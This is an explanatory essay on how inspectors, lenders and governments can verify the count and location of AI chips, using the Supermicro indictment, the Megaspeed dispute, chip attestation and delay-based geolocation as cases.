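Suppose a company declares 5,000 chips at each of two data centers but has secretly sold 1,000 of the chips at the first. Inspectors will visit the first site on Monday and the second on Friday. The weekend before, the company moves 1,000 chips from the second site to the first, and it moves them back after Monday's inspection. The inspectors count 5,000 chips at each site, although the company has only 9,000 in total.

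If inspectors also check serial numbers, the company has to relabel the borrowed chips to match the first site's list. This takes more work but is possible if the numbers are on stickers. It would be much harder if inspectors also read the identifiers stored in the chips.

The IAEA addresses this by inspecting both facilities simultaneously or within a short period. Similarly, when fraud is a risk, the PCAOB suggests that a financial auditor may want counts at all locations on the same date. For a company with 40 data centers, this would take 40 teams, and the company could still borrow chips from another company.

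At plants that make nuclear fuel, the IAEA can replace simultaneous inspections with random, short-notice ones. The operator submits details of its operations to an electronic "mailbox" in nearly real time, and inspectors compare what they find with what the operator has already declared. The operator can't adjust its figures after learning of the visit, and it doesn't know when it would need to have borrowed material in place.

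Data centers could use a mailbox too. Each site would submit its rack map and log of chip movements every hour, say, and inspectors would check a randomly chosen site against its latest entry. Operators already keep much of this information to run their buildings. But the logs would reveal much about an operator's business, so it might prefer to submit a locked copy that inspectors could open only during a visit.

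Some AI hardware is harder to borrow than others. To move 1,000 chips, a company would need to transport 125 eight-chip servers or 14 very heavy racks. It would also have to disconnect any liquid-cooled rack from its pipes and reconnect it. Customers using the chips will notice that their machines have stopped. Spare servers and ones still waiting for electricity would be easier to borrow, so inspectors should check idle hardware with particular care.

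Simultaneous inspections would not expose North and South, because the servers they share never move. The two banks' inspectors would need to compare lists or mark each server as they counted it.

### Seals on machines that need repair

The IAEA uses seals so that inspectors don't have to recount everything at each visit or count an item twice. A seal joins the parts of a container so that nobody can open it without leaving evidence, but it doesn't lock the container. The simplest seals are single-use wires or cables with a numbered, uniquely marked body. Electronic seals monitor a loop of optical fibre, record each opening and closing, and can sometimes report remotely.

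The IAEA requires its inspectors to examine the seal, the way it is attached and the container itself, because someone could cut through the back of a box and leave the seal on the front intact. Many server racks have removable side panels and openings for cables and cooling, so sealing only the front door would not be enough.

Nuclear fuel in storage can stay in a sealed container for years, but staff need access to working servers. If technicians opened each of the 139 racks once a month, they would break four or five seals a day, mostly to replace ordinary parts such as fans and power supplies. Inspectors would soon have to either ignore broken seals or check chips every day.

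Seals would be more practical on the trays that hold the chips than on whole racks. A GB300 NVL72 rack has 18 trays with four GPUs each, and technicians can slide each tray out separately. If the cover of each tray were sealed, they could replace a power supply elsewhere in the rack without breaking a seal. The 10,000 chips would need 2,500 seals instead of 139, but most would stay intact longer. When a tray needed repair, the technician could photograph the seal, record the serial numbers of the chips going in and out, and fit a new seal under a camera.

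An inspector would then check the trays with new seals and only a small sample of the rest. Seals can break by accident, so the IAEA responds to a broken one by verifying the material itself. An inspector should likewise check the chips in a tray with a broken seal, and not assume that they are gone.

Scher and Thiergart propose that international inspectors count the chips in a data center and then install security cameras, mainly to make sure declared chips don't leave. A camera at the loading bay would record a rack leaving without filming customers' equipment in use. It would be less likely to catch someone carrying out a few chips in a bag.

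Seals and cameras have an advantage in data centers that they lack at some nuclear plants, because an inspector can count the chips again if a seal fails. Chips are separate objects with serial numbers, while a plant that handles uranium powder or liquids can only measure its stock with some error.

### How much notice to give

Announced visits are useful for a full count because the operator can prepare its lists, provide technicians to open the machines and move customers' work elsewhere. But it can also bring back missing chips, or borrow some, before the inspectors arrive.

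A periodic visit can be almost as easy to prepare for as an announced one. If inspectors come every March, the operator knows when to expect them. A US bill, the Chip Security Act, would require exported AI chips to have some protection against diversion, and one of the permitted methods is "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that inspections should be random or at very short notice, because the operator could otherwise move incriminating equipment. Rehman is a blogger with no legal experience, but the objection is sound. The bill's wording allows random dates, so whether operators could predict inspections would depend largely on how the Commerce Department applied it.

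The benefit of a surprise visit depends on how long the chips are gone. Suppose an operator lends its chips to a forbidden customer at another site for 30 days a year. One visit on a random day has about an 8% chance of falling within that period, and with four such visits the chance that at least one does is about 29%. If the chips are gone for good, a single unannounced visit is enough, provided the inspector checks a large enough sample.

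Random inspection dates don't help much if inspectors give two weeks' notice and the operator can retrieve the chips in three days. The notice should be shorter than the time it takes to move, install and start the hardware, which might be a few hours for a stack of idle servers and several days for liquid-cooled racks.

The PCAOB lists surprise visits as one way for auditors to respond to a risk of fraud, such as observing inventory on unexpected dates or at unexpected locations. Its *Fraud Risk Resources* notes that auditors must include some unpredictability in their work, though they could do this by checking unusual items instead. But a lender may not have the right to visit unannounced. CoreWeave's May 2026 loan agreement, for example, requires notice and makes the borrower pay for only one visit a year.

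Frequent visits are expensive, however much notice the auditor gives. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes on-site inspections as effective but best kept for high-risk exports, because they take so much labour. BIS has a small budget for the number of chips it controls, so the report suggests that it could accredit private auditors to do some of the work. No such accreditation system exists yet.

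A cheaper option is a video call in which the auditor tells someone at the data center where to point the camera. The call can start within minutes of the first notice, and one auditor could check several distant sites in a day. Avellar warns that operators could stage the call or use AI to generate the video. The auditor could make this harder by choosing racks at random during the call and asking staff to open them, but would still be relying on the operator's video.

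## What happened when inspectors went to look?

Supermicro, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips, audited a customer's stock at a warehouse in Southeast Asia in August 2025. US prosecutors allege that thousands of the servers there were fakes and that the real ones had already gone to China. Nvidia's staff visited sites used by another customer, Megaspeed, and Nvidia's chief executive later said the company had counted every chip. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Outsiders still can't tell where all its chips are.

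### The Supermicro indictment

On 19 March 2026 prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment against three people connected with Supermicro. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker.

The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* that Liaw and Chang had executives of a Southeast Asian company, called Company-1 in the indictment, order servers as if for its own use. Prosecutors say that Supermicro delivered the servers, often through Taiwan, that Company-1 had them repacked and sent to buyers in China, and that nobody involved had the required US licence.

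Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. That figure is the value of the sales, though headlines often give it as the value of the smuggled hardware. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth of hardware was diverted to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. At $350,000 for an eight-chip server, that would be roughly 1,460 servers with 11,700 chips.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that he pleaded guilty under an agreement with prosecutors and is due to be sentenced in September 2027. It also reports that the servers went through a Thai company to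 Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, which denies receiving them.

Liaw has pleaded not guilty. The court postponed his trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer revealed that a grand jury had demanded documents from Supermicro, according to *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026). Chang was still a fugitive when Sun entered his plea. Sun's plea supports the prosecutors' account of the warehouse, but it doesn't prove their allegations about Liaw.

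Supermicro is not a defendant, and its chief executive, Charles Liang, calls the company a victim. In a statement quoted in *Supermicro's cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs* (Gerut, 2026), the company said the alleged conduct broke its policies and compliance controls.

### Two inspections, some of the same replicas

Supermicro's audit took place in August 2025, about three months after the alleged burst of shipments. The Commerce Department followed in December 2025 with a post-shipment verification, a visit to check that exported goods are where the exporter said they would be.

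Prosecutors allege that the conspirators filled a rented warehouse with non-working replicas of Supermicro's servers for the August audit. Before the Commerce inspection, Sun and another broker allegedly put serial-number labels on some of the same replicas. Sun also made false statements to the Commerce officer, according to the indictment. Prosecutors call this an attempt to pass the inspection, which leaves open whether the officer believed the servers were real.

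Supermicro's compliance team noticed Company-1's growing purchases, put shipments on hold and started audits. Liaw and Chang allegedly took steps to remove the holds, according to a summary of the indictment, *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and worked with Company-1's executives to manage access during audits. During one inspection, Supermicro's auditor was off-site, entertaining himself at Company-1's expense, according to the prosecutors' account in The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war*.

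If this is true, people who wanted the sales to continue influenced who inspected the stock and what the auditors could see. They could also get around the compliance team's holds. The arrangement would have been better if an audit committee had chosen the inspectors and only someone with no stake in the sales could lift a hold. But Liaw, a co-founder, sat on the board, so even this would have needed directors willing to overrule him.

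A replica that cannot run can pass inspection only if the inspector relies on its appearance and labels. Checking more servers this way would not have helped, because an inspector who can't recognise a fake would miss all of them. But if nearly all the real servers were gone, as prosecutors allege, switching on a single server of the inspector's choice would probably have exposed the fraud.

Few warehouses have the power and cooling to run many boxed servers at once, because an eight-chip H100 server can draw about 10 kilowatts. An inspector could instead pick a handful and have them taken under supervision to a data center for testing. The delay and expense would be small relative to stock worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

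The auditors also had reason to ask why the servers were in a warehouse. AI chips lose value as newer ones appear, so a genuine cloud company would want to rent them out as soon as possible. A shortage of electricity or a construction delay can explain why servers are in storage, but the company should then have evidence, such as a lease for the space where the machines will go.

Chang allegedly helped produce false leases to show that Company-1 had enough data center capacity. The auditors could have tested these by writing directly to the hosts named in them, much as checks with Rockwell exposed the forged computer leases at O.P.M. They could also have tested the leases against the electricity the servers would need. At $350,000 each, $2.5 billion buys about 7,100 servers, which would need roughly 70 megawatts at full load, not counting cooling. Few buildings in the region could supply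 that much, so the auditors would have had few hosts to ask.

Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and the other broker preparing the replicas, and prosecutors published images from the footage. Scher and Thiergart's proposal for cameras at declared data centers would be useful in a case like this only if someone independent received the footage before the inspection. If investigators obtain it months later, it can help convict people but won't recover the servers.

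### Supermicro's two board investigations

Supermicro's board had looked for export violations before the indictment. In October 2024 its auditor, Ernst & Young, resigned mid-audit, saying it could no longer rely on what management told it. The board had appointed one director, Susie Giordano, as a special committee to investigate. With help from a law firm and forensic accountants, she reviewed 11 export transactions and saw no evidence that anyone at the company had tried to evade export controls (Gerut 2026, *Supermicro launches internal probe after cofounder's arrest*).

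Prosecutors say the scheme began around October 2023, so it was already under way. A review of 11 transactions could easily have missed it. If Company-1 had accounted for 5% of export transactions and Giordano had chosen the 11 at random, there would have been a 57% chance that none involved Company-1. Picking one of its orders might not have revealed the scheme either, because the paperwork allegedly named Company-1 as the end user, so the committee would have needed to look for the actual servers.

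After the indictment, two directors led a second investigation with a different law firm and forensic accountants. They reviewed Company-1's transactions and a selection of other customers' purchases. Supermicro (2026) announced in August that they had found no evidence that any current member of senior management knew of the alleged scheme. The company dismissed some employees for breaking its policies or code of conduct.

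Supermicro also announced that the investigation had not found that it "directly sold export-controlled products to known restricted parties or locations". That would be true even if every allegation in the indictment were proved, because Supermicro sold the servers to Company-1, which was not a known restricted party. The finding may help investors judge the company's managers, but the announcement doesn't give the number of Company-1's servers that the investigators located.

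Gerut reports that the US securities regulator has demanded documents about the customer in the indictment, and that Taiwanese authorities detained four Supermicro employees for questioning in July 2026 over sales to a technology company. Unlike Supermicro's board, these authorities can demand records from people outside the company.

### Megaspeed's imports and Nvidia's visits

The dispute over Megaspeed is about a large difference between what the company imported and what visitors have seen. Nobody has charged the company with a crime, and there is no public evidence that anyone showed inspectors fakes.

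Megaspeed began in 2023 as the offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company (Shilov, *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*). It buys Nvidia hardware for data centers in Southeast Asia and rents out the computing power. Customs records compiled for Bloomberg show that it imported at least 136,000 GPUs, worth $4.6 billion. The average is about $34,000 per GPU, a plausible price for chips that arrive inside servers.

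Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand Blackwell chips at Megaspeed's data centers. According to Nvidia, they also visited warehouses but could not inspect some of the boxes there.

The US government began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 Commerce officials asked Nvidia for its records of sales to the company, and a month later Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no-sell" list, according to Business Standard's *Why has US put Nvidia-linked Megaspeed on trade blacklist?*. Stopping sales limited how many more chips Megaspeed could get from Nvidia but did not help locate the chips it already had.

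Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, nevertheless told Bloomberg on 29 October 2026 that Nvidia had studied Megaspeed's use of the chips and "counted every one", according to IBTimes UK's *'I Counted Every One of Those Chips'*.

Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Huang about this on 3 December, when he was testifying under oath. He replied that his statements had been truthful and that he had believed Megaspeed was not sending chips to China. He also said at the hearing that recent press reports had raised new questions about Megaspeed and that he wanted a thorough investigation, according to TRT Haber's *Nvidia CEO'su Huang, "karmaşık ve geniş" tedarik zincirinin, çip kaçakçılığına zemin hazırladığını*. He accepted that smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia's chips, as Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing*.

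Nvidia's claim that it "counted every one" can't be tested unless Nvidia gives the list it counted against, the date of the count and the number of chips it found. A company like Megaspeed can buy Nvidia's chips from several server makers, so Nvidia could find every chip on its own list and still miss a batch that a server maker had sold to Megaspeed without telling Nvidia. The count could also be wrong for chips on the list, because Nvidia could have counted unopened boxes and their labels, and the Supermicro case shows why that is not the same as counting chips.

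According to the transcript that Hendrix (2026) published, Warren argued that the count must be wrong because Megaspeed's chips were reportedly appearing in Shanghai. Loan filings revealed restricted hardware there, but they don't establish that it came from Megaspeed because they don't show who sent it. Gigabyte could help settle where it came from by telling US investigators which Malaysian customer bought its GB300 rack. The investigators could then check whether that customer, or any company linked to it, had supplied hardware to Megaspeed or received any from it.

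Nvidia also had reasons to prefer a reassuring answer. It had earned large sums from selling to Megaspeed, and Jensen Huang has acknowledged a personal relationship with Alice Huang, Megaspeed's founder and a former executive. Nvidia's count may still be correct, but an auditor would want a second confirmation from a party with less at stake. Server makers and data center hosts could provide part of that confirmation, though the server makers also profited from the sales.

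### Imports, contracts and site counts

Megaspeed's public figures seem to contradict one another partly because they measure different things.

| Evidence | Figure | What it measures | Why it can differ from current stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import records | At least 136,000 GPUs, worth $4.6 billion | Hardware that entered a country over several years | Some may have left again, and some shipments may be missing |
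| Purchase commitment | About $2 billion | What the company agreed to buy over a year | Orders can grow, shrink or arrive late |
| Visits to data centers | A few thousand Blackwell chips | What Nvidia's staff saw at the sites they visited | Older models, boxed hardware and other sites are extra |

The $2 billion figure comes from a New York Times report, summarised by Shilov, about a commitment Megaspeed made around mid-2024. It doesn't conflict with the $4.6 billion in imports, which cover a longer period. At the average import price, $2 billion would buy about 59,000 GPUs, but the commitment alone doesn't show that Megaspeed received any of them.

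Import records are better evidence that hardware arrived, since a shipper and a customs office both handle the paperwork. But they record movements rather than stocks, so a server imported into Singapore and later sent to Malaysia would appear in both countries' import records. Descriptions may also be too vague to distinguish a chip from a complete server, or false, as the Shanghai "storage chassis" description may have been. An analyst can correct for some of these problems. Bloomberg gives its figure as "at least", which suggests that it leaves some hardware out.

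The 136,000 figure is for GPUs in general, while the few thousand chips are only Blackwells, so subtracting one from the other would not give the number that went to China. A fair comparison would also need to include the older chips that visitors saw and everything at sites they did not visit. Megaspeed could have most of its hardware in places that Nvidia's figure leaves out, or it could have lawfully sold chips to another company in the region.

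Accountants and nuclear inspectors can bring such figures together in a material balance:

opening stock + receipts − shipments and losses = closing stock

Megaspeed was new in 2023, so its opening stock was close to zero. If it received 136,000 GPUs and none left, inspectors should be able to find all of them in its data centers and warehouses, in repair shops or on trucks. If they find fewer, Megaspeed should have a document for each chip that left, and the recipient should confirm receiving it.

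In a hypothetical example, inspectors find 80,000 GPUs running and 6,000 at repair shops, and another company confirms buying 10,000. That leaves 40,000 to account for. Megaspeed says they are in sealed boxes, and the labels on the boxes match. If the inspectors can open the boxes, they may find all 40,000 and account for every chip. If they can't, anywhere from zero to 40,000 chips could be missing, however carefully the inspectors counted everything else.

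The inspectors would not need to open every box, since a small random sample would probably reveal a large shortage. Megaspeed could reasonably object that strangers might damage expensive equipment, but its own technicians could open and test the chosen servers while the inspectors watched. Without such a test, the boxed hardware should go in the balance as "declared, not verified".

Finding all 136,000 GPUs would answer the charge of physical diversion, but it would not show whether Megaspeed had rented computing power to customers it should have refused. Megaspeed rented much of its hardware to Alibaba, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*, so a Chinese customer could have used chips that never left Malaysia.

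### Official inspections and Megaspeed's own inventory

Megaspeed says that BIS, the US export control office, has inspected it and that it cooperated. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* points out that the company has not disclosed what the inspectors examined or whether they found any violations. An official inspection can range from a full count to a tour of one room, so the fact that one took place is weak evidence about 136,000 GPUs.

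The Malaysian government is investigating whether Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, re-exported any of the hardware it had imported. After months of work, the government had not established whether it had. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said there was no evidence that the hardware had left the country. His statement is weak reassurance, because a few weeks later his trade minister told Parliament that the government did not know who was importing the chips.

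On 12 November 2026, Megaspeed announced that it had hired a US law firm to make a comprehensive inventory of its GPUs and assess its compliance with export rules. It did not disclose how many GPUs it owned or which models. A full inventory is the right kind of check, and an outside firm has a reputation to protect. But Megaspeed is the firm's client, so it may be able to limit the work or keep the results confidential.

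The law firm should start the inventory from the serial numbers of the hardware that Nvidia and the server makers sold to Megaspeed and its subsidiaries, because Megaspeed's own asset register may leave chips out. The firm should compare those serial numbers with the customs records. It could then record each chip as running, in storage and tested, transferred with the recipient's confirmation, or missing.

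The firm would also need access to every site at about the same time, so nobody could move servers ahead of its staff. If it sent its findings to BIS and Megaspeed together, readers would have less reason to suspect Megaspeed of removing awkward results. BIS could then revisit a few sites to check the firm's work. Megaspeed could arrange this without publishing its customers' names or server locations.

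Chips may move to another site during the count. A data center host has terminated Megaspeed's lease, and hardware usually has to move when a tenant leaves. Any earlier count at that site is then weak evidence of where the chips are now. An inspector could ask the host for its record of what left, when and with which carrier, and ask the next site's operator to confirm what arrived.

The US blacklisting may cause more moves. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six linked companies on the Entity List, so selling them US technology requires a licence, which is likely to be refused, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal*. The department based its decision on a risk of diversion, so it didn't have to prove that any chips had reached China. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls.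 Alibaba, whose Singapore unit Apex Enterprise Solutions is on the list, calls that listing "erroneous" and says Apex never diverted restricted chips.

NextShark reports that Malaysia plans to tell its data centers not to host or serve any of the seven companies. If hosts comply at once, Megaspeed will have to move or sell hardware that investigators are still trying to count. Malaysia could require hosts to keep the machines in place, switched off if necessary, until inspectors have recorded their serial numbers and tested a sample.

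## Can a chip prove its own identity and location?

A serial number on a label doesn't prove a machine's identity, because people can replace or fake the label. FlowTex's staff changed the plates on their drilling machines, and prosecutors allege that two brokers put serial-number labels on replica servers. Recent AI chips also hold a secret number that can't be moved to another machine as a label can. A chip can use this number to sign a message that proves its identity or state, a process called attestation.

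### How attestation works

1. During manufacture, the maker gives each chip its own secret key, a very long number that should never leave the chip.
2. The maker issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip. In one of its network adapters, for example, Nvidia stores a certificate in write-protected memory during manufacture, according to Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*.
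3. The checker sends the chip a fresh random number, called a challenge.
4. The chip signs the challenge, together with a report on its own software, using the secret key.
5. The checker tests the signature with the public key, makes sure the maker has not revoked the certificate, and looks for the chip on the declared list.

Suppose, for example, that a chip's secret key is 7, its public key is 3, and both sides keep only the remainder after dividing by 33. The checker sends the number 4 as a challenge. The chip calculates 4⁷, which leaves 16, and sends that back. The checker then calculates 16³, which leaves 4, the original challenge. Only the real chip can sign this way, because real keys are so long that nobody can work out the secret key from the public one.

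The challenge must be new each time, or a company could record a chip's answer, sell the chip and replay the recording. According to *GPU Claims*, the result of Nvidia's check includes the challenge, along with an overall pass or fail and the certificate's status. A lender that chose the challenge could therefore tell whether the borrower had forwarded last month's result.

A developer's question on Nvidia's forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, describes a further step in which the checker compares the chip's firmware and driver (the software that runs it) with the maker's reference values. This can reveal tampering, but a lender who only wants to count chips may not need it.

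Attestation takes longer than reading a label because someone has to install the chip and switch it on. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests that inspectors use printed serial numbers for a first check and confirm them with attestation. Supermicro's alleged replica servers would have failed attestation because a server has to run to produce a signature.

Whoever checks a chip still has to trust its maker. Anyone can test a signature, but only Nvidia knows which keys it put into real chips. Even Intel's separate verification service forwards evidence from Nvidia GPUs to Nvidia, and it can't complete the check if Nvidia's service is down. Most lenders could probably accept this dependence on Nvidia, but a government might not if it suspected Nvidia of miscounting its customers' chips.

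### What Fleet Intelligence reports, and to whom

In December 2025 Nvidia announced a monitoring service, now called Fleet Intelligence. Customers install a small program that sends data from their servers to Nvidia's cloud service, and they see the results on a dashboard. Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists the data collected, including each GPU's serial number, a separate unique identifier and the server's public internet address.

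GPUs that support attestation also send signed evidence to Nvidia's attestation service, which returns a pass or fail. Nvidia runs this check daily or whenever the customer asks. Customers can download a report and could send it to a lender or auditor, but an auditor should prefer to get it directly from Nvidia, as with any other confirmation.

The dashboard's labels are weaker evidence of location. The operator can assign its machines to a "compute zone" when it enrols them, but Nvidia treats this information as optional. A server might appear under "Johor" only because the operator entered that name. The service can also estimate a GPU's location from the time its signals take to reach Nvidia's servers. PC Guide, citing Reuters, says this is about as accurate as locating a device by its internet address.

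Nvidia says its Fleet Intelligence program can read information from GPUs but can't change their settings. According to TRT Haber, Jensen Huang told senators on 3 December 2026 that Nvidia was introducing the service to detect and prevent smuggling. It could help an honest company show that its chips are where they should be, but it is optional, and a smuggler would not install it.

The service accepts Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but it doesn't offer attestation on Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200. Those two can attest through Nvidia's confidential-computing tools, which protect customers' data while a chip processes it. According to Nvidia's *Attestation*, these tools require an H100 or a later chip that supports the feature, so older models such as the A100 can't use them.

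Nvidia offers Fleet Intelligence free to owners, operators and cloud tenants, so the cloud company in Malaysia and its customer might both enrol the same GPUs. Nvidia could detect the repeated identifiers, but only by comparing different customers' accounts.

### Measuring distance by delay

Light in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a signal goes from a known computer to a chip and back, the chip can be no farther away than:

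maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A computer at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge and times the signed answer. The signature identifies the chip, and the delay limits how far away it can be. A round trip of 10 milliseconds, for example, puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres of the landmark. Each landmark gives a circle on the map, and the chip must be where the circles overlap.

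A signed answer that reaches a landmark in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds would show that the chip was not in mainland China, which is more than 1,500 kilometres away. The chip could still be outside Malaysia, because the circle of possible locations also covers Singapore and parts of Thailand and Indonesia. Even a 30-kilometre circle could cover both Singapore and neighbouring Johor, where Malaysia has many data centers. This precision is good enough for many export checks but poor for a treaty that counts chips by country.

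*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), illustrates the method with a landmark in Osaka. A signal from a data center in Tokyo took 4.665 milliseconds one way, so the chip had to be within 933 kilometers of Osaka, which excludes China. A signal from Shanghai took 24.24 milliseconds, for a limit of 4,848 kilometers. That circle includes Shanghai but also all of Japan, so the slower signal can't show whether the chip is in China.

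A fast reply is much better evidence of a chip's location than a slow one, because internet traffic often takes detours and equipment along the way adds delays. IAPS found that a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds on average, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. It estimated that delay-based methods are accurate to roughly 10 to 1,000 kilometres, depending mostly on the method and the landmarks.

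Later tests support that range. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, measured delays to rented GPUs whose hosts had declared their locations. In one run, the smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 kilometres, which ruled out nine of 11 false locations but not Reykjavik for a server said to be in Sofia. With far more measuring points, they rejected all 11 false locations for each of two other servers. They placed a server with a B200 chip within 44 kilometres of its declared site and one with an older V100 within 270 kilometres.

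The precision of each location estimate depended mostly on the closest landmarks. One landmark got a reply from the B200 server in 0.79 milliseconds, so the server could be at most 79 kilometres away. The nearest usable landmark to the V100 gave a limit of 298 kilometres. But for the B200, at least, the timed reply came from the server's network connection, not the GPU. The test therefore shows how accurately the method can locate a server, but not that it can tie a particular chip to that place. It also involved no hosts known to be trying to cheat.

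### Faking a location

An operator can delay a chip's answers to make it seem farther away. IAPS cites research in which such delays moved a computer's apparent location by up to 1,000 kilometres and escaped detection 74% of the time. A checker can set a time limit and treat the location as unconfirmed if the answer arrives late. The operator can then use delays to hide where the chip is, but not to make it seem closer than it is.

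Making a chip seem closer is harder, but an operator can lease dark fibre, unused cable that avoids the detours and congestion of the public internet. IAPS estimates that leasing about 100 kilometres of fibre from Kaliningrad in Russia to Gdańsk in Poland would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. A chip in Kaliningrad could then appear to be in Gdańsk if the checker expects ordinary internet delays.

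Signals in dark fibre stay within the limit of 200 kilometres per millisecond, but signals over a radio or laser link might exceed it. The checker could allow for those links by using the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. The circle for a 10-millisecond round trip would then grow to a radius of 1,500 kilometres, and far more honest chips would fail to prove that they were outside a forbidden country. IAPS thinks this might happen in more than half of cases.

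Someone could also take over the landmarks. IAPS cites a study in which manipulating a third of them shifted the estimated location by about 700 kilometres. Putting more landmarks near the data centers of interest improves accuracy, but a hostile government could reach some of those landmarks.

Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The 2024 study estimated that a software-based system with at most a few dozen landmarks would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* gives a higher estimate of up to $1 million for the software, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. At $350,000 each, about 36 AI servers would cost $12.5 million.

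### Stolen keys and other ways to identify a chip

A smuggler who extracted a chip's secret key could put it on an ordinary computer in Malaysia, which would answer challenges while the real chip worked in China. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that Nvidia did not design its attestation to resist advanced attacks by people with physical access to the chip, who could use tools such as ion beams and laser microscopes. Extracting the keys from 10,000 chips would be a lot of work, but a government might do it.

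Researchers have proposed identifying chips by small differences in how each one runs. In their test, many parts of a GPU raced to add 1 to a shared counter. The order in which the parts finished varied between GPUs but stayed similar on the same one. Across 480 runs on 24 H200s, the researchers matched a run to the right GPU 98.8% of the time, and every time when they used the better of two runs. Matching one chip among 24 is much easier than matching one among millions, and they have yet to establish whether the pattern stays stable over years of use or when the temperature changes.

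The test also takes too long to combine easily with a distance check. Each run lasted about 2.9 seconds. A cheat who could run it 1% faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough for a signal to reach a chip 2,900 kilometres farther away and return. Tee and Happel recognise this problem and say the method needs much more testing.

Another approach is to protect the key better. Scher and Thiergart describe a tamper-proof enclosure around the AI chip and a small security processor that could destroy the chip if someone tried to open the enclosure. They estimate that development would take one to two years, and that producing the devices and fitting them to existing chips would take about another year. Until then, attestation is probably safe enough for checking an ordinary borrower, but not a state determined to cheat.

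### Challenging two declarants at once

In the earlier example, two special-purpose companies, North and South, each pledged 1,000 servers to a different bank, but the building held only 1,500. Suppose each server contains eight chips. The banks could ask one checker to test both lists:

1. The checker sends a different challenge to each company at the same time and gives both an hour to reply.
2. Each company has every chip on its list sign its challenge.
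3. The checker tests the signatures, then compares the identities of the chips that signed.

The checker receives 16,000 answers but finds only 12,000 distinct identities, because the 4,000 chips in the shared servers answered for both companies. Relabeling the servers would not have helped North or South.

If two companies declare the same chip, the checker can detect the overlap because the chip's identity appears in both companies' answers. The checker can't rely on one company running out of chips to answer with, since a shared chip can easily sign both challenges within the hour. Comparing answers from different weeks would also reveal the overlap, but the companies could say that one had sold the chips to the other in between. That explanation is much less plausible when both answers arrive within an hour.

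The same test would expose borrowed chips. In the earlier example, a company with 9,000 chips declared 5,000 at each of two data centers. It could forward challenges sent to the first site over the internet to chips at the second, but the checker would see 1,000 identities twice. If the sites were 2,000 kilometres apart, forwarding would also add at least 20 milliseconds to the round trip, which a landmark near the first site should detect.

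Unlike simultaneous visits by inspectors, electronic challenges don't require a team at every site, and they let the checker test every chip instead of a sample. If all the chips on both lists answered, the checker would find every chip the lists share.

This works only if certain conditions hold:

- Each chip has its own key, and nobody has copied it.
- The maker has certified only real chips.
- Both declarants answer to the same checker, or to checkers who compare identities.
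- The declared chips are switched on, connected and able to attest.

Stolen keys weaken the check for duplicate identities less than they weaken location checks. A copied key has the same identity as the original, so using both still produces a duplicate. To invent extra chips, a company would need keys from real chips that nobody else was declaring, such as broken ones it had kept. The checker could make that harder by requiring companies to hand over broken chips before removing them from the list.

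When a customer has whole servers to itself, the cloud company may also need the customer's permission to run an attestation program on them. A lender that wanted regular challenges would need both the loan agreement and the customer's contract to require them.

### Chips that can't answer

Chips can't respond to a challenge if they are boxed, switched off, disconnected from a network or too old to have the feature. A checker should list these chips as unverified, not missing. If North and South each had 600 chips that didn't respond, up to 600 chips could still be on both lists.

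Delay-based checks also can't locate chips that are switched off during shipping or storage. A smuggler could redirect a server before it is first switched on, so a missing signal could mean that the server is in Shanghai, in a warehouse or waiting for electricity. The checker would have to follow up with the buyer.

For hardware in storage, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes random return requests. An authority would pick a chip by serial number and give the holder 24 to 48 hours to send it to a nearby US embassy or similar office. The short deadline would make it hard to bring a chip back from another country. A data center could usually comply with a request, since its technicians already replace faulty chips (about 0.45% a year in one group of 1,056 GPUs). Office staff would need to guard against replicas, and attestation would be a good way to do so.

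An operator can refuse an electronic challenge, just as it can refuse an inspector. Huang told senators that Megaspeed had blocked some inspections of shipments, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Attestation might quickly confirm which of Megaspeed's running chips were genuine, but someone would still have to inspect chips in unopened boxes by hand.

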